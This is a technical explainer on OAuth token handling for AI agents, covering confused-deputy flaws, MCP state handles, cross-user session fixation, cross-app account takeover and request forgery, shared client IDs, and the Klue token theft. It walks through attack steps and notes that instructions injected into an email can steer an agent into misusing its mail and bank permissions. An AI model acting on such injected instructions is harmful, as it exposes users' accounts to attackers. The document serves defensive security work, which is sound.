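In the unsafe versions, a single value from the model determined both which mailbox to open and whether Ben could open it. A safe design has to keep naming a connection separate from being authorized to use it. The model can propose a connection, but other software must decide whether to allow the call:

`allow if may_use(session.user, connection, action)`

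The model's output may supply the connection and the action, but it must not supply the user or the rules behind `may_use`. Mellafe Zuvic applies this restriction to every earlier stage too, so a model may not help write the list of permitted accounts. Otherwise, injected text could change the list before anyone checks a call against it. Ibrahim and Li similarly require a check of the agent's identity and delegated authority at each request.

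This check stops Ben from opening Ana's mailbox, but it may not stop an instruction in the stranger's email, because the session and the connection both belong to Ana. The check would also have to consider the action and, ideally, where the instruction came from. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend keeping separate records of who delegated authority to whom and where each piece of content originated, and using both to decide whether to allow a call.

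### Capabilities carry their own authority

Hardy seems to draw the opposite conclusion. According to the GNU software project's short definition of *confused deputy*, the problem can arise when a system separates designation from authorization. Hardy's solution was to join them. In a capability system, a reference to a file is also the permission to use it. The compiler would have held a capability for `(SYSX)STAT`, and the user would have passed it another for the debugging file. The user could not have passed one for `(SYSX)BILL` because he didn't have one.

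Both solutions address the same fault, which is that the compiler used its own authority to act on a file name supplied by the user. A session check keeps the name but tests it against the requester's permissions. A capability system removes names that carry no permission.

Capabilities are a poor fit for agents if the model handles them as text. An operating system can let a program use a capability without letting it copy the capability elsewhere, but text in a model's context can end up in a log or a reply. If `conn-82` carried its own authority, it would be another bearer token. The application can instead hold the capability on the model's behalf. When Ben starts a task, the application's code can create a `search_mail` function that works only on his mailbox, and give the model only the function and its `query` input. Jin and colleagues similarly describe what their broker grants as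 a "non-exportable action capability".

An agent can also narrow a capability before passing it to another agent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adopts the rule that a holder can pass on a weaker capability but never a stronger one. An assistant that can read all of Ana's mail could then let a second agent read only one folder.

Hardy's solution relied on a programmer to decide which capability the compiler would use for each output. A model makes such choices at every step, based on text that an outsider may have written. If Ana's agent can read bank letters and send mail, an injected instruction can make it use both permissions. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor which ignores the content and quantity of the data cannot prevent leaks to a destination that the agent is allowed to use and an outsider can observe.

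### State handles in the July 2026 MCP revision

The handles that replaced sessions in MCP's July revision resemble connection identifiers. Each handle refers to something the server keeps between calls, such as a shopping basket (`basket_id`) or an open browser (`browser_id`). In *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, Alexander (2026) explains that the model should see these handles so that several agents can add to one basket while each keeps its own browser. The drawback is that handles will appear in chat logs, copied text and prompts to other agents.

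Alexander recommends that servers with user authentication treat the handle as a name and check it together with the caller's identity on every call. Google does the same with document IDs, which appear openly in web addresses. A server without authentication has no identity to check, so anyone who has a handle can use it. Alexander recommends that such handles contain at least 128 bits of randomness and expire after a limited time. About 40% of the live servers that Zhou and colleagues found offered their tools without authentication.

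Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers that implement authorization from treating possession of a handle as authentication. It recommends storing state under `<user_id>:<handle>`, with the user ID taken from the verified token. If Ben presents Ana's handle, the server looks under his user ID and finds nothing. Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* points out that nearly the same rule applied to the old session IDs. Descope, which sells identity software, worries that developers will overlook the rule now because a handle "looks like a business object, not a credential". Alexander reports that MCP's Python development kit broke the earlier rule by looking up sessions by ID alone, so any signed-in user who obtained someone else's ID could take over that session.

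Unlike a basket handle, which refers to something on the server that issued it, a connection identifier refers to an account at another company. An MCP server that looks up Ana's mail tokens by her identity needs a handle only if she has connected more than one mailbox.

### The reply from those who favour custody

Supporters of keeping tokens in a central service can accept all this and still argue that stealing a token is worse than misusing an agent's access to it. Yu and colleagues warn that a secret inside the agent's software can turn a brief injection into lasting control of the account. When the service proxies the agent's calls, an attacker loses access once he loses influence over the agent, and until then the service can log or refuse his requests. Model Context Protocol describes a similar risk when clients use tokens directly at a provider, because they bypass any rate limits,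 request checks and monitoring on the MCP server.

Suppose the token service lets an agent read 200 messages an hour. An attacker who steers Ana's agent for an hour can read at most 200 messages. A thief who steals a one-hour token and copies ten messages a second could take 36,000. If Ana's company notices the agent being misused, it can disable the connection, and the next proxied call will fail. It cannot retrieve a stolen token, and some mail hosts accept even a revoked token until it expires.

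*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) tested a broker, written in about 160 lines of Python, that checks every tool call outside the model. Four simulated attacks, including a confused deputy and the replay of a stolen token, succeeded against a standard agent setup, and the broker blocked all four. The researchers designed both the broker and the tests, so the result does not show how well the broker would withstand attackers who adapt to it. Besides hiding the credential, the broker gives each agent a short-lived, limited grant and checks every call against it, so the experiment supports authorizing actions at least as much as it supports keeping the token from the agent.

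Keeping the token away from the agent helps least when a single call does the damage. Forwarding one bank letter would not exceed a typical rate limit, and the log would show a valid request from Ana's agent. The company could disable the connection a minute later, but it could not get the letter back.

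## Whether the person who consents is the person whose agent gains access

A check on every tool call works only if the token service has recorded the right owner for each connection. If the service has stored Ben's mail tokens under Ana's user ID, a rule that restricts Ana to her own connections will still let her agent read his mail. An attacker can create a false record like this by starting a consent flow and getting someone else to finish it. Luo and colleagues call this attack cross-user OAuth session fixation (COSF). The attacker doesn't need to steal a token or plant instructions for a model.

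### Why the token service can't see who is consenting

In ordinary OAuth, the application that starts the flow also receives the callback, which is the request that carries the authorization code. Ana's browser sends the application's session cookie with the callback, so the application can check that the `state` value belongs to her session.

A token service receives the callback at its own web address. Ana's browser doesn't send the application's cookie there, because browsers send a cookie only to the site it belongs to. The service can identify who began the flow from `state`, but it can't identify who is using the browser at the end.

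This can also happen within one company. A phone app normally opens the consent page in the phone's browser, where the user may never have signed in to the application. Würtele and colleagues explain that some developers work around this by putting a session identifier in the link. Whoever opens the link continues the session of the person who requested it.

### Alice's link and Bob's mailbox

Model Context Protocol's November 2025 specification describes the attack with two users of the same honest MCP server. Alice is malicious and Bob is her victim. With a mail host as the provider, it goes like this:

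1. Alice asks her agent for something that requires access to a mailbox.
2. The MCP server creates a consent address at the mail host.
3. Alice's client shows her the address and asks whether she wants to open it.
4. Alice sends the address to Bob instead.
5. Bob opens it and approves, thinking that he is connecting his own mailbox.
6. The mail host sends the callback to the MCP server, which assumes that Alice has finished her request.
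7. The server stores Bob's tokens under Alice's identity.

Alice can now tell her agent to search Bob's mail. Hiding Bob's token from her agent doesn't prevent this, because she can do it without ever seeing the token. Short-lived access tokens don't prevent it either, because the server will use the refresh token to renew access for her.

Bob has little reason to be suspicious, because the link leads to the real mail host and the consent page names a service he already uses. If he later checks the mail host's settings, he will probably see a single entry for that service, which he expects.

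Bob may not see a consent page. Some providers remember that a user has approved a particular client ID and skip the page the next time. Alice's flow uses the same client ID as Bob's earlier one, so a single click can be enough. The application's existing users are therefore the easiest targets. Arcade.dev, a token service vendor that Luo and colleagues warned in April 2025, says that most victims would still have to consent actively. Whether that is true depends on the provider and on how many targets have already connected their accounts.

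AWS warns that a user may also gain access to another person's account by accidentally sending them the consent address.

### Why `state` and PKCE both pass

Suppose the token service creates `conn-70` for Alice and gives her a link containing `state=h2m6`. When Bob finishes the flow, the usual OAuth checks all succeed:

| Check | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect address | The address in the link and the one registered for the client | They match, because the link is genuine |
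| `state` | `h2m6` in the callback and `h2m6` stored with `conn-70` | They match, because Bob's browser carried Alice's value |
| PKCE | The service's code verifier and the challenge in the link | They match, because the service made both for this flow |
| Client secret | The secret the service sends and the one on record | They match, because the service is the real client |

None of these checks compares Alice with Bob. PKCE detects an authorization code that someone has moved from one flow to another. Here Bob's browser makes the authorization request and brings back the code from that same request, so PKCE detects no problem.

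It is less clear whether `state` should have stopped the attack. OAuth's security rules require the client to tie `state` to the browser session that began the flow, and Würtele and colleagues say COSF may be viewed as a violation of this rule. Luo and colleagues think the rule is underspecified for cases where the user's session is on another site or device. They report that most developers tie `state` to a browser session.

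A variant of the attack supports their view. Some token services issue a link to their own site, such as `/oauth?auth_session_id=6064`, instead of a link to the provider. When a browser opens this link, the service sets a cookie and redirects the browser to the provider. At the callback, the service compares `state` with the cookie, much as the rule requires. But if Bob opens Alice's link, his browser receives a cookie for Alice's session, and the comparison succeeds.

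COSF is the reverse of login request forgery, the older attack that `state` was meant to stop. Snyk's *OAuth mistake takeover part two* describes a case in `fastapi_users`, a Python library for user accounts, where each `state` value worked from any browser for about an hour.

| | Login request forgery | Cross-user session fixation |
|---|---|---|
| Who consents at the provider | The attacker | The victim |
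| Whose session in the application gets the connection | The victim's | The attacker's |
| Usual result | The victim works in the attacker's account | The attacker uses the victim's account |
| Whether PKCE can prevent it | Yes | No |

The library's developers fixed the flaw by saving a random value in a cookie when the flow starts and checking it at the callback. This works because the same site handles the user's browser at both steps. When an application requests a consent link from a token service, the request goes directly from server to server, so the service has no browser in which to save a cookie. If it waits to set the cookie until someone opens the link, it can't reliably identify that person.

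The attack is named after session fixation on ordinary websites, in which an attacker gives the victim a session identifier before she logs in and then uses the same identifier after she has logged in. Websites prevent this by issuing a new identifier at login. Luo and colleagues point out that a new identifier would not prevent COSF, because the session belongs to the attacker's account from the start.

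### Forty vulnerable vendors

Luo and colleagues published the main study of this attack at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They compared how products link outside accounts to their own users, then looked for products in which one user could finish another's flow. They confirmed that 40 vendors had susceptible products, including makers of ordinary apps, integration platforms and services for AI agents. This count does not show what share of all vendors is vulnerable. Vendors paid the researchers $35,850 in rewards for their reports.

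An earlier comparison by Luo and colleagues was smaller, but it is clear how many services it covered. By their Black Hat talk in August 2025, they had found the flaw in five of seven token services. Two of the five had fixed it and a third was working on a fix. Both unaffected services belonged to Microsoft, which had issued an advisory in 2018 about a phishing attack involving its Azure token store.

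To look for the flaw in phone apps, the researchers built a scanner called OASIS. It examines an Android app's code without running it, in two phases:

1. It searches a large collection of apps for those that link outside accounts. A screen that shows well-known brand names beside their logos is a sign of this. The scanner excludes apps that exchange the authorization code on the phone, and apps that only open another app installed there.
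2. It looks for code in the app that reads both `code` and `state` from the callback address. If it finds such code, it classifies the app as secure, because the phone app knows which user is signed in and can check the callback. Otherwise, it assumes that a server handles the callback and relies on the session in the link.

The researchers tested OASIS on 27 apps that they had confirmed do link outside accounts:

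| | Scanner reported a flaw | Scanner reported no flaw |
|---|---:|---:|
| App was vulnerable | 20 | 3 |
| App was secure | 0 | 4 |

OASIS found 20 of the 23 vulnerable apps. By its rule, the three it missed must contain code that reads both values, so an app can handle the callback on the phone and still fail to check the user. OASIS raised no false alarms, but this is weak evidence because the test included only four secure apps. The scanner had also selected apps by their features, so the proportion that were vulnerable (23 of 27) is not a reliable estimate for Android apps in general.

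The researchers also demonstrated the attack on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. The attacker asked an agent application to connect a Dropbox account and sent the resulting link to the victim. If the victim had approved the application before, one click connected the victim's Dropbox to the attacker's account without showing a consent page. Amazon responded by adding the session-binding check.

### Sending the browser back to the application

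Some simpler remedies do not prevent the attack. When Arcade.dev redesigned its consent flow, it first considered PKCE and then a cryptographic signature on the initial request. A signature would not stop Alice, because it would prove only that the request was genuine, and hers is. A short time limit makes the attack harder, but Alice can still message Bob while he is at his desk, and the limit must give honest users enough time to consent.

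Arcade.dev also considered comparing the user's identity at the provider with their identity in the application. Some providers don't report who consented, and others identify people differently, for example by GitHub username or email address. The comparison would also block Ana from connecting a private mailbox to an assistant she uses under her work address.

The remedy that Luo and colleagues recommend sends the browser back to the application before the connection becomes active. With Alice's link, it works as follows:

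1. Bob approves, and the mail host redirects his browser to the token service with the code and `state`.
2. The service finds that the flow belongs to `conn-70`, but does not yet activate the connection. It creates a random one-time value and redirects Bob's browser to the application with it.
3. Bob's browser is now on the application's own site, so it sends his session cookie. The application reads his user ID from the session.
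4. The application sends the one-time value and Bob's user ID to the token service, along with its API key.
5. The service compares Bob with Alice, the user on record for `conn-70`, and refuses to complete the connection.

If Alice had consented herself, the two user IDs would have matched and the service would have activated the connection. The one-time value must be new because Alice already knows `state` from starting the flow. If `state` were enough for step 4, she could wait for Bob to consent and then complete the check from her own browser.

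In Luo and colleagues' other version of the defence, the service passes the code and `state`, instead of a one-time value, through the browser. Bob's code is then the part that Alice doesn't know.

AgentCore relies on the application to check that the person who consented is the person whose agent gains access. According to AWS's *CompleteResourceTokenAuth*, the call that confirms a match contains identifiers for the consent session and the user.

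A developer can easily implement this check so that it always passes. If the application looks up the consent session in its own database, finds that Alice started it and sends her user ID to the service, the service compares Alice's ID with itself. AWS therefore tells developers to take the user's identity from the session in the browser and not from a remote cache. AWS's toolkit for local development runs the return page for the developer, so an application can work in testing before anyone has written the real check.

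The token service can't take over this step completely, because only the application can recognise its own users. Luo and colleagues conclude that developers who outsource OAuth must still take some responsibility for it. Arcade.dev avoids this for internal projects and prototypes by having users sign in to Arcade.dev during the consent flow. For products with outside customers, it sends the browser to a page of the application. Arcade.dev says this prevents the attack in all cases, but it has not published an independent test.

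### Checking the user before consent

An MCP server can compare the users on its connect page, before the user reaches the mail host's consent page. Bob would fail this check and never reach the mail host. The specification also warns that the check must still work if an attacker changes the address.

A check before consent is not enough by itself. Alice can open the connect page in her own browser, pass the check, and stop at the redirect to the mail host. The redirect address is an ordinary consent link, which she can send to Bob.

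Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports a very similar attack on an MCP server run by the payments company Square. That server showed its own consent page before sending users to Square's authorization server. The researchers approved the first page as the attacker, copied the next address and opened it as the victim. Square's authorization server had a record of the victim's earlier consent, so it did not show a consent page. With one click, the researchers gained access to the victim's account through the MCP server and could read transaction history and bank account details. The attack exploited the same weakness in the early check as COSF, but it targeted the client's access to the MCP server rather than the server's access to a provider.

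The specification requires the person who started the request to be the one who completes it, so the server must check the user's identity at the callback as well as on the connect page. An MCP server that receives the callback on its own site can do this without a further redirect by comparing `state` with the session cookie.

In the servers that Obsidian Security studied, the cookie showed only that some browser had started the flow, not which user had. An attacker who controlled any subdomain of the server's site could put her own cookie in the victim's browser and pass the server's cookie check. The researchers demonstrated this with the website builder Wix, but they simulated the hijacked subdomain on their own computer, so they did not show that an outsider could have attacked Wix. They recommend giving the cookie a name that starts with `__Host-`, because browsers do not let subdomains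 set such cookies for the main site. A cookie that identifies a signed-in user needs the same protection, or Alice could make Bob's browser appear to be hers.

### When an attacker can change the return address

Sending the browser back to the application creates a new risk. In some designs, the request that starts the flow also says where the browser should go after consent. If Alice can change that address, she can defeat the check:

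1. She starts a flow and replaces the return address with a page she controls.
2. She sends the consent link to Bob, who approves.
3. The token service redirects Bob's browser to her page, which records the one-time value or the authorization code.
4. She opens the application's real return page in her own browser and supplies what she has recorded.
5. The application reads her session and reports that the user is Alice, which matches the record.

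An open redirect is a redirect that an outsider can aim at any address. Luo and colleagues found two in Microsoft's token service behind Power Automate, Power Apps and Azure Logic Apps. Session fixation did not work there because the service sent the browser back to the application.

In the Power Apps case, the browser should have returned to a page at `make.powerapps.com`. The researchers instead sent it to a community page at `ideas.powerapps.com`, where they had planted a script that forwarded the authorization code to another server. They used the attack to read Outlook email. In the Logic Apps case, they sent the browser to a different version of the genuine return page. That version passed the code to whichever window had opened the page, even one belonging to another site. Microsoft has fixed both flaws.

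Both pages were on Microsoft domains, so a rule that accepts any address on a trusted domain would not have stopped either attack. Luo and colleagues recommend that the token service compare the whole return address with a registered one, without wildcards. Alternatively, the service can keep the address out of any request that the user's browser can change. AgentCore requires developers to register the return address in advance.

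### Agents in chat apps

An agent in Slack or Telegram often has no website where the user is signed in. The application identifies Ana by the Slack account she writes from, but her browser has no session with the application. A web page can reopen the Slack app, but Luo and colleagues explain that it is hard to return the browser's result to the conversation with the agent.

Chat also makes accidents more likely. Suppose Ana asks an assistant in a group channel to search her mail, and it posts a consent link there. If Ben clicks first, the service may link his mailbox to Ana's account.

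Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Azure AI Bot Service use a PIN for these channels. After the user consents, the browser shows the PIN, and the user copies it into the chat with the agent. The token service activates the connection only if the right PIN arrives from the account that started the flow. If Bob follows Alice's link, only he sees the PIN. Alice would have to persuade him to send it to her, which is harder than getting him to click but not impossible.

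Luo and colleagues also suggest OAuth flows designed for two devices, such as the device authorization grant, which is used when a television shows a short code for the user to enter on a website from her phone. Few providers support these flows for this purpose, and Würtele and colleagues note that similar attacks exist against them. With the device grant, Alice already has the code that Bob needs to enter, so she only has to send it to him. Microsoft's PIN is safer in this respect because it appears in the browser of the person who consented.

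As a weaker measure, the token service can show another consent page at the callback. Bob could then see that he is connecting his mailbox to someone else's account, if the page shows whose account it is and he reads it. Luo and colleagues would eventually like chat apps to accept callbacks from the browser, so that users don't have to copy codes.

Coding tools can have a similar problem when they can't show a consent address or complete the check afterwards. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now offers a managed consent portal* (2026) introduces a web portal for users of these tools. An administrator shares the portal's address with the team, and each person connects their accounts there before starting work.

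### The draft update to OAuth's security guidance

The update by Würtele and colleagues covers this attack by name, unlike the 2025 security guidance by Lodderstedt and colleagues that it updates. The Internet Engineering Task Force's OAuth working group has adopted the update as a draft. Luo is one of the update's four authors, so it does not independently confirm his findings, but the working group's adoption shows that others take the problem seriously. Version 03 dates from July 2026 and expires on 7 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it or the task force publishes it as a standard. The text can change until publication.

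In version 03, Würtele and colleagues require the client to make sure that the same person starts and finishes each consent flow. They prefer the simplest solution, in which the client recognises the user from an existing session instead of creating a new one for the consent flow. If that is impossible, then before exchanging the authorization code for a token, the client must check that the new session belongs to the user who started the flow.

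The draft allows several ways of making this check when the callback arrives on a site that can't see the user's session:

- The developer can move the callback to the site that holds the session.
- The client can ask the user to sign in again at the callback.
- The client can redirect the browser back to the site or app where the flow began, as long as an attacker can't control the address.

AgentCore's documentation describes a check before the service fetches the token, as the draft requires. A token service could instead exchange the code first and withhold the finished connection until the application had confirmed the user. That would protect Bob from Alice, but it would not comply with the draft's wording. The service would also still hold a working token for Bob's mailbox after rejecting the flow, and would need to revoke it.

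All of these duties fall on the client, here the application and the token service together. The mail host receives a valid request from a registered client and consent from the mailbox's real owner, so it can't detect that the client will give someone else access.

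## Whether the token service keeps customers and tools apart

Even when every connection has the right owner, the token service has to keep its customers, called tenants, separate from one another, and do the same for its connectors. One service may act as the OAuth client for hundreds of agents that belong to different tenants, and for all the providers those agents use. Some tenants and connectors may belong to attackers. If the service mixes up two connectors, it can send Ana's authorization code to a stranger. Someone who breaks in may get every tenant's tokens. An application that stores only its own users' tokens for one mail host has no second connector to mix up, and a break-in exposes only that application's tokens.

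### A malicious connector and an honest provider

In ordinary OAuth, the provider is usually a well-known company and the client could be anyone. *Universal Cross-app Attacks* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that platforms with an open marketplace reverse this. A company such as Google or Microsoft runs the client, and any developer can add a connector that names their own server as the provider.

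Suppose Ana's assistant has such a marketplace and she has already connected her mailbox. An attacker publishes a connector called Receipts. Its consent page and its token endpoint, the address where a client exchanges codes for tokens, are both on his server. He also starts a mail connection of his own so that he can copy the mail host's consent address, which contains the assistant's client ID. The attack then goes like this:

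1. Ana connects Receipts. The token service creates `state=q8w1`, records that this flow is for Receipts and sends her browser to the attacker's page.
2. The attacker's page immediately redirects her browser to the mail host, using the copied address with `state=q8w1` in it.
3. The mail host receives a valid request from a client that Ana has approved before, so it may skip the consent page. It sends her browser back to the token service with a code for her mailbox.
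4. The service confirms that `q8w1` belongs to Ana's session and looks up the connector for this flow, which is Receipts.
5. The service sends the code to the token endpoint for Receipts, and so to the attacker.
6. The attacker can't redeem the code himself because he doesn't have the client secret. He starts another mail connection under his own account and puts Ana's code into the callback. The service redeems it and stores her mail tokens under his account.

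Luo and colleagues call this cross-app OAuth account takeover (COAT). The attacker never receives Ana's token, but he can read her mail through his own agent. The check in step 4 succeeds because `state` shows how the flow began, not which provider issued the code.

PKCE normally stops an attacker from inserting a stolen code into his own session. Here, however, the attacker's page creates the request to the mail host, so he can include the PKCE challenge from a flow he has already started. The mail host ties Ana's code to that challenge, so the check passes when the service later sends the verifier for his flow.

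The attack is a practical form of the mix-up attack, which researchers first described in 2015 and 2016. It seemed mostly theoretical then because it required a client that already worked with a malicious provider, and a website that offers sign-in through Google is unlikely to add an attacker's server as an alternative. But a marketplace may well accept an attacker's connector if it looks harmless, and the attacker can change how the server behaves after the review.

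### Request forgery

Some platforms instead identify the connector by its redirect address, which is different for each connector. The service sends any code that arrives at `/mail/callback`, for example, to the mail host. This prevents the takeover but allows an attack in the other direction, called cross-app OAuth request forgery (CORF).

The attacker first approves a connection to his own mailbox and keeps the code without using it. When Ana connects Receipts, his page sends her browser straight to `/mail/callback` with his code and her `state` value. The service redeems the code and links his mailbox to her account, replacing hers if she had already connected one. He can't read her existing mail this way, but he can read whatever her assistant later saves or sends through the new connection.

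| | Account takeover (COAT) | Request forgery (CORF) |
|---|---|---|
| How the service identifies the connector | From `state` or the session | From the redirect address |
| Whose code the attacker uses | Ana's | His own |
| Where the service first sends the code | The attacker's server | The mail host |
| Result | Ana's mailbox is linked to the attacker's account | The attacker's mailbox is linked to Ana's account |

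The `state` value was meant to stop forged callbacks, but here Ana did start a flow, and her `state` value is valid for any connector.

### Sixteen of eighteen platforms

Luo and colleagues collected 24 widely used platforms and dropped six that did not let outside developers publish connectors. Of the other 18, 16 were vulnerable: four of the six workflow automation platforms, all eight virtual assistants and all four smart-home platforms. Eleven allowed account takeover and the other five allowed request forgery. Of the eleven, seven used one redirect address for many connectors and five used separate addresses without checking them properly (one platform had both problems).

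To test the platforms, the researchers built a tool called COVScan, which alters the traffic between the tester's own browser and the platform. It needs no malicious connector, only two existing ones, A and B:

1. If A and B have the same redirect address, the tool reports that the platform is open to account takeover.
2. Otherwise, it starts a flow with A and changes the callback to B's address. If the connection still succeeds, the platform has ignored the address and relied on `state`, so it is open to account takeover.
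3. If that fails, the tool repeats the test and also substitutes a code from B. Success means that the platform is open to request forgery, and failure means that it checks for a mismatch.

Three of the platforms had fixes in place before the tool existed. On the other 15, the tool's results matched those of attacks that the researchers carried out by hand on their own accounts. The researchers did not submit a malicious connector to any platform that reviews connectors before publishing them, so they did not test whether a reviewer would have caught it.

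On nine platforms, the attack needed only one click. An ordinary link could start a connection, even to a connector that the attacker had never published. The attacker's page could also change the settings in the copied address of the consent page. For GitHub, Dropbox and Xiaomi, the researchers found a setting that skipped the consent page for anyone who had already approved the platform.

The most serious flaw was in Microsoft Power Automate. It received a severity score of 9.6 out of 10 and affected more than 50 of Microsoft's own applications. One click could give an attacker access to a victim's Outlook mail or the secrets in her Azure Key Vault. Even a victim without a Power Automate account only had to be signed in to Microsoft, because Microsoft's own applications never ask for consent there.

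By November 2024, the researchers had reported the flaws to all 16 platforms, and 11 had responded. Nine had fixed the problem, six completely and three by adding a consent page. The researchers also examined four open-source platforms, including Nango, and found that none had a defence. At the time, Nango used the same redirect address for every connector, and Trigger.dev, which relied on Nango to link accounts, had the same flaw.

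### Comparing the connector at both ends

To prevent both attacks, the service has to give each connector its own redirect address, record the connector when the flow starts, and check at the callback that the code arrived at that connector's address. In Ana's case, the record names Receipts but the code arrives at the mail connector's address, so the service stops before sending the code anywhere. The attacker can't make the mail host send the code to the Receipts address, because the mail host accepts only the address registered for its own client. Zapier and IFTTT, the two platforms that passed the tests, already made this check.

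Separate addresses don't help if the service never compares them. Power Automate had separate addresses for Microsoft's own connectors but identified the connector from `state` alone.

The draft update to OAuth's security guidance by Würtele and colleagues requires clients that work with several sets of tools to make the comparison, unless they meet strict conditions for another defence. It calls the attack cross-toolkit OAuth account takeover and extends it to services that mix up tenants as well as connectors. If two tenants can each have a connector named `mail`, the identifier in the redirect address must include the tenant as well as the connector name.

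Services that have used one address for everything take the longest to fix, because every connector's developer has to register a new address with the provider. If the service switches overnight, connectors that haven't changed over will stop working. Some vendors showed users an extra consent page during the transition. That page has to appear before the service sends the code to a token endpoint, because once the code is sent, the attacker may already have it.

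### Attacks from another tenant

On a shared token service, a company can't fully protect itself from malicious connectors by approving every connector its agents use. Anyone can usually open an account and add a custom connector, because developers need that feature to reach providers the service doesn't already support. An attacker can therefore use a malicious connector in his own tenant to steal an authorization code meant for a connector in another tenant.

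Luo and colleagues demonstrated an attack on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore in which a malicious tenant's connector sent the victim's browser on to Dropbox. AgentCore used one redirect address for all tenants and connectors, so Dropbox returned the authorization code to that address, and AgentCore forwarded it to the attacker's connector. Amazon now adds a random identifier to each connector's redirect address and checks that it matches during the flow.

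In their Black Hat talk, Luo and colleagues described a similar attack on Microsoft Copilot Studio. A company had restricted its agent to its own employees, so the attacker could not sign in. He built his own agent on the same platform, gave it malicious endpoints and sent an employee a link. One click by the employee gave him a code that let him sign in to the company's agent as that employee and use its data and tools. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too.

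The talk reported cross-tenant takeover at six of seven token services and left the seventh undetermined. By 2026, Luo and colleagues had found confused-deputy threats between tenants at eight providers of such services. That number appears to cover both cross-tenant takeover and the sharing of client IDs.

These attacks can work even when the honest company's developers have written their agent's code correctly and chosen honest connectors. Those developers cannot inspect what the token service does with another tenant's callback.

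### Why issuer identification is little used

OAuth already has another defence against mix-ups. Under RFC 9207, a 2022 standard, the provider adds its own identifier, called the issuer, to the redirect that carries the code. In Ana's case, the redirect might include `iss=https://mail.example`. The service would compare this with the issuer for Receipts and stop because they don't match.

Few providers have adopted the standard. Each provider has to change its own software to support it, whereas separate redirect addresses use a feature that OAuth has had from the beginning. A platform with thousands of connectors, many from small developers, can't wait for every provider to make that change.

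The service also needs a reliable record of which issuer to expect. In all the token services that Luo and colleagues investigated, someone entered each provider's details by hand. If an attacker can enter the mail host's issuer next to his own token endpoint, the issuer check passes and the attacker still gets the code. To prevent this, the service must look up the issuer's real endpoints in a file that the provider publishes on its own domain. Würtele and colleagues accept issuer checks in place of connector checks only if the service has dropped the old implicit grant and relies on this lookup while it runs, instead of copying the endpoints into its settings once.

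An issuer identifies only the provider, not which of its connectors a platform is dealing with. Luo and colleagues give the example of an official Dropbox connector and another developer's version with extra features. Dropbox would return the same issuer for both, so the service could not use it to decide which connector should receive the code.

### One client ID for many agents

Ana can also unknowingly give a second agent access to her mailbox. Token services often supply ready-made connectors that include the service's own client ID and secret, so developers don't have to register with every provider. All agents that use the ready-made mail connector therefore share one client ID at the mail host.

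Suppose Ana approves mail access for her assistant. An attacker builds another agent on the same token service and gets her to click a link that starts connecting that agent to her mail. Both agents use the same client ID, which Ana has already approved, so the mail host may issue a code without asking her again. The service then stores the tokens under the attacker's tenant.

A unique redirect address doesn't prevent this, because the code goes to the right connector. Checking that the same person started and finished the flow doesn't prevent it either, because the token service leaves that check to the application, which in this case belongs to the attacker.

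Luo and colleagues found the problem at three of the seven services in their talk. They recommend that a platform share a client ID only among its own agents and require outside developers to bring their own. Würtele and colleagues require one of two remedies:

- Each customer of the service registers its own client with the provider and gives the service the credentials. The provider then asks for consent separately for each customer, and Ana normally sees one consent page. The customer has to repeat the registration at every provider it uses.
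- The service keeps its single registration but shows its own consent page, which names the particular customer. This saves the registration work, but Ana may have to approve two pages, one from the service and one from the provider.

With either remedy, applications under the same management may still share a registration.

A shared client ID also makes it harder for Ana to withdraw her consent. The mail host's settings page can list the token service but not the agents that use it, so revoking access there would probably disconnect all of them.

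### Theft from the company that holds the tokens

An attacker who breaks into a token service can steal tokens without having to confuse the service. Two recent thefts show what can happen when one company holds OAuth tokens for many others. The companies that were breached didn't sell token services for AI agents, but they held their customers' tokens in much the same way as such a service does.

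In August 2025, a group that investigators call UNC6395 used stolen tokens from Drift, a chat product by the software company Salesloft. According to Hackread's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Hits Customer Data*, the group exported large amounts of data from more than 700 Salesforce accounts, where companies keep customer records. It searched for keys to Amazon's cloud and Snowflake, a data storage company. In November, another group stole data with tokens from a third vendor, Gainsight.

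Klue's Battlecards product gives sales teams information about competitors. According to a *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, Klue detected a break-in on 12 June 2026. A group calling itself Icarus had stolen the tokens that connected Klue to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, HubSpot, SharePoint, Google Drive, Slack and other services.

Klue could hide its customers' tokens from everyone else, but the intruders reached them with an old credential. In a statement that Nudge Security quotes, Klue called it a "compromised legacy credential associated with an integration service". The security company Huntress, itself a victim, said it was a testing credential that was no longer used but still worked. ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* (2026) summarizes that account, in which the intruders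 entered on 11 June and added code to Klue's systems to collect tokens.

Salesforce Ben's *Another OAuth Hack* cites the security company ReliaQuest, which said the attackers used scripts to copy large numbers of Salesforce records over about 24 hours. ReliaQuest said the attackers generated OAuth tokens, while Klue said they obtained existing ones. Both could be true if the attackers stole refresh tokens and used them to get new access tokens.

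eSecurity Planet's *Klue Breach Exposes Salesforce Data at Cybersecurity Firms* puts the number of affected organizations at nine or more and names ten, among them HackerOne, Huntress, Recorded Future and Snyk. Several said the thieves had reached only the data available through the Salesforce connection, not their products or internal networks. OneTrust (2026), another customer, confirmed that the thieves had used the tokens to access customer-relationship data. On 16 June, Huntress staff received emails demanding payment.

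Klue revoked credentials and tokens, removed the attackers' code, disabled the affected integrations and informed law enforcement. Salesforce disabled its connection to Klue on 17 June, five days after Klue detected the break-in, and said its own platform had no flaw. Klue's chief executive explained that the company later restricted which automated steps could run when it builds its software (Smith, in *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary*). Klue also worked on restoring the integrations safely.

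In these accounts, no AI agent plays a part in either theft. The thieves used the stolen tokens directly, and at Klue they did so with scripts. They may have used AI to write the scripts, but they did not need to influence anyone's model. Keeping the tokens out of an agent's context would not have prevented either theft, because the thieves took them from the company that stored them.

### One large store or many small ones

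The alternative to a token service is for each application to store its own tokens. Suppose 200 applications have 500 connections each. The chances of a break-in below are assumptions, chosen to show how the two arrangements differ:

| | Each application stores its own tokens | One token service stores them all |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of a break-in at each store in a year | 2% | 0.5% |
| Connections exposed by one break-in | 500 | 100,000 |
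| Average connections exposed in a year | 2,000 | 500 |
| Chance of at least one break-in in a year | 98% | 0.5% |

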